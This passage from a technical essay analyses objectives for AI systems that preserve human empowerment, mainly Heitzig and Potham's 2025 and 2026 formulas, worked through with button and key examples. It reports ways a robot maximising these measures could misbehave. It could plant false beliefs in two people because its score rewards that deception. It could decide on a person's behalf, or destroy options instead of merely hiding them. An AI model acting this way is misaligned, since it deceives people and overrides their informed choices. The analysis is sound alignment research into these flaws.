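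The robot then calculates C(g), the chance that the person attains g by behaving in this way, given what the robot will really do. This can differ from what the person expects. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

With the exponent ζ = 2, reliable options count for more. Two certain outcomes give 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit. Four outcomes with probability 1/2 each give 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. Cote's sum is 2 in both cases.

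For a person who always makes the best choice given the labels, the eight buttons give W = log₂(n + 1/(8 − n)). A person who knows the wiring can reach any goal with probability 1, so W = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With no labels, that probability is 1/8 for every goal, so W = log₂(8 × 1/64) = −3 bits.

| Labels | Known options (N) | Chance of the wanted outcome (M) | Context-dependent empowerment | Cote's sum (F) | Heitzig and Potham, 2025 (W) |
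|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 bits | 1 | −3 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 2 | 0.19 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 2 bits | 4 | 1.68 bits |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 bits | 8 | 3 bits |

The figure of −3 assumes we average the chances over all the wirings the person considers possible, as Heitzig and Potham do in a version for people with partial information. If we fixed the wiring and the person always pressed the leftmost button, one goal would have a chance of 1 and the rest 0, which would give 0 bits.

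A negative score has odd consequences. A single button with a known effect gives 0 bits, so eight unlabelled buttons score lower than having no choice, although the average reward is 1/2 either way. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can carry out one of two tasks itself or let a person choose between them with two buttons. Labelled buttons give the person up to 1 bit, so the robot should label them. But unlabelled buttons give −1 bit, while carrying out either task without asking gives 0, so a robot that couldn't explain the buttons would score better by deciding for the person.

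The model of behaviour also lowers the score of long menus. If all the buttons have labels and β = 3, the person's power is 2.14 bits with 8 buttons and 2.40 with 19, but 1.51 with 100, because mistakes become more common as the menu grows. Ordinary empowerment would keep rising as buttons were added.

To combine people's scores, the robot calculates

U = −(Σ_h 2^(−ξW_h))^η

where W_h is the power of person h. Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1, which gives great weight to people with little power. Suppose two people each face eight buttons. If one of them has seven labels and the other has none, the sum in brackets is 1/8 + 8 = 8.125. If each has three labels, it is only 0.625, and a smaller sum is better. The exponent η, which is greater than 1, discourages the robot from concentrating people's power in a few moments. The robot adds up U over time, giving less weight to the distant future, and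 favours actions with high totals without always taking the top one, in case the measure has left out something important.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from some of the squares. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. The obstacle was physical, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would treat a person who lacked information.

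### Why the 2026 version can't go below zero

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms. Both versions discount the chance of attaining a goal for delay. In the 2026 version, with γ between 0 and 1:

- C_g(s) = 1 if the goal is already true in state s.
- C_g(s) = 0 if s is a final state where the goal is false.
- Otherwise, C_g(s) = γ × the average of C_g(s′) over the possible next states s′.

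Individual power is again log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ. The axioms explain this form. For example, power must increase when some chance of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1. Power must also add up across unrelated problems, which requires the logarithm. Two separate sets of eight labelled buttons offer 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, which is 6 bits, the sum of 3 bits from each set.

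The lower limit of zero comes from an axiom called coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. So wherever a person is, some goal is already true and contributes 1 to the sum. The sum can't be less than 1, so its logarithm can't be negative. The 2025 version requires only that every course of events eventually attains some goal. If the goals are the eight outcomes, none of them is true before the person presses a button, and the sum can be as low as 1/8.

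To satisfy coverage, we can add a ninth goal that the person attains just by standing at the buttons. With γ close to 1, power is log₂(1 + 1/8) = 0.17 bits without labels and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with the wiring known. With the same change in the example of the robot with two tasks, leaving the person with two unlabelled buttons now gives log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits, which is better than the 0 bits for deciding on the person's behalf.

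Heitzig and Potham still give the symmetric range from −log₂ k to +log₂ k, for k outcomes, as a reason for choosing ζ = 2. They drop coverage to get that range, so this reason is weaker for their final measure.

### Who supplies the model of what people know?

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, argue that a measure can guide an agent's next action only if the agent can compute it from the information it has. An agent choosing between rooms can compute M or context-dependent empowerment in this way. But its information doesn't include a lever it has never heard of, and any false beliefs it has will affect the result. Preferences between menus don't solve this problem either, because they show what people expect to learn, not whether they will learn it.

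A robot that measures a person's power needs to be told what that person knows. Heitzig and Potham take the model of human behaviour as given. They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking", particularly about people.

Suppose a manual explains the eight buttons. A robot that is certain the person has read it will calculate a power of 3 bits. If the robot thinks there is only an even chance of this, the 2025 version for partial information averages 1/8 (for 3 bits) and 8 (for −3 bits). The result, 4.06, is as bad as knowing that the person's power is −2.02 bits. Doubt about what people know lowers the score sharply, which gives the robot a strong reason to make sure they know. A robot that is wrongly certain has no such reason.

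The list of goals is another input that can be wrong. If the list contains a hundred slightly different goals that outcome 1 would satisfy, a label on that one button gives the person over 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding this by treating each state in the model as exactly one goal.

### Informing people and misleading them

As the table shows, all these measures go up when someone adds correct labels. Heitzig and Potham also prove that if a robot that always maximises its measure is dealing with one perfectly rational person, it can do at least as well by openly committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. The person can then plan around what the robot will do.

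With more than one person, the robot may do better by misleading them. In an example in the 2025 paper, two people each have one goal, and each can cooperate or defect:

| Choices | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If both have correct beliefs about each other and respond optimally, exactly one of them cooperates. If the robot instead makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, because each expects a chance of 1/3 from cooperating and only 1/6 from defecting. Each then ends up with a chance of 3/4. With ζ = 2, the sum that the robot tries to keep low is 10 when their beliefs are correct and 3.56 when they are false.

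Heitzig and Potham report this problem themselves. They are not sure that the result is undesirable, since it increases total human power by their measure, but they suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts.

The robot gets credit for the deception because C(g) measures a person's chance of success, whatever that person believes. Each person expects a 1/3 chance and gets 3/4, but neither could have chosen this result knowingly. The number of known options, N, is higher here when the beliefs are correct. If the second person knows that the first will cooperate, she knows that defecting will get her what she wants, which gives her one known option. With the false beliefs, neither person has any. But N takes no account of the first person, whose chance is only 1/3 when the beliefs are correct.

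### A hidden key and a destroyed key

Suppose a robot can either melt the only key to a room or hide it in one of 1,000 identical drawers. Hiding the key barely changes a measure that assumes a perfect decision-maker, because the best policy would open the right drawer first. If the owner has time to open only one drawer, the repaired measures give nearly the same result whether the key is hidden or melted. For the goal of getting into the room, Cote's grade is 0.001 if the key is hidden and 0 if it has melted. Heitzig and Potham's formula squares the chance of getting in, which reduces the difference to one in a million. N is 0 in both cases.

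This is accurate if the owner needs to get in immediately. But if the key is hidden rather than melted, someone could give it back to her just by telling her which drawer it is in.

Suppose all eight buttons have labels, and the robot must either peel off the labels or destroy seven of the buttons. Cote's sum falls to 1 in both cases. On Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure, the person's power falls to −3 bits if the robot peels off the labels and to 0 if it destroys the buttons. The 2026 version, with the ninth goal, gives 0.17 bits and 1 bit respectively. On either version, a robot that considered only the person's power immediately afterwards would destroy the buttons, although labels are much easier to replace.

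Measures that look further ahead can avoid this if the model includes what people will learn. If the owner can open one drawer per step and γ is 0.99, C_g is about 0.099 when the key is hidden and 0 when it has melted. If there is an even chance that someone will tell her the right drawer before she has to choose, M is about 0.5 for the hidden key. These figures depend on predictions about what she will find out, so a robot that overestimates her chance of finding the key will be too willing to hide it.

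Another solution is to report one number for what the agent can choose now and another for what it could choose if it learned everything relevant. Using Cote's sum for both, peeling off the labels gives 1 for the first and 8 for the second, while destroying seven buttons gives 1 for both.
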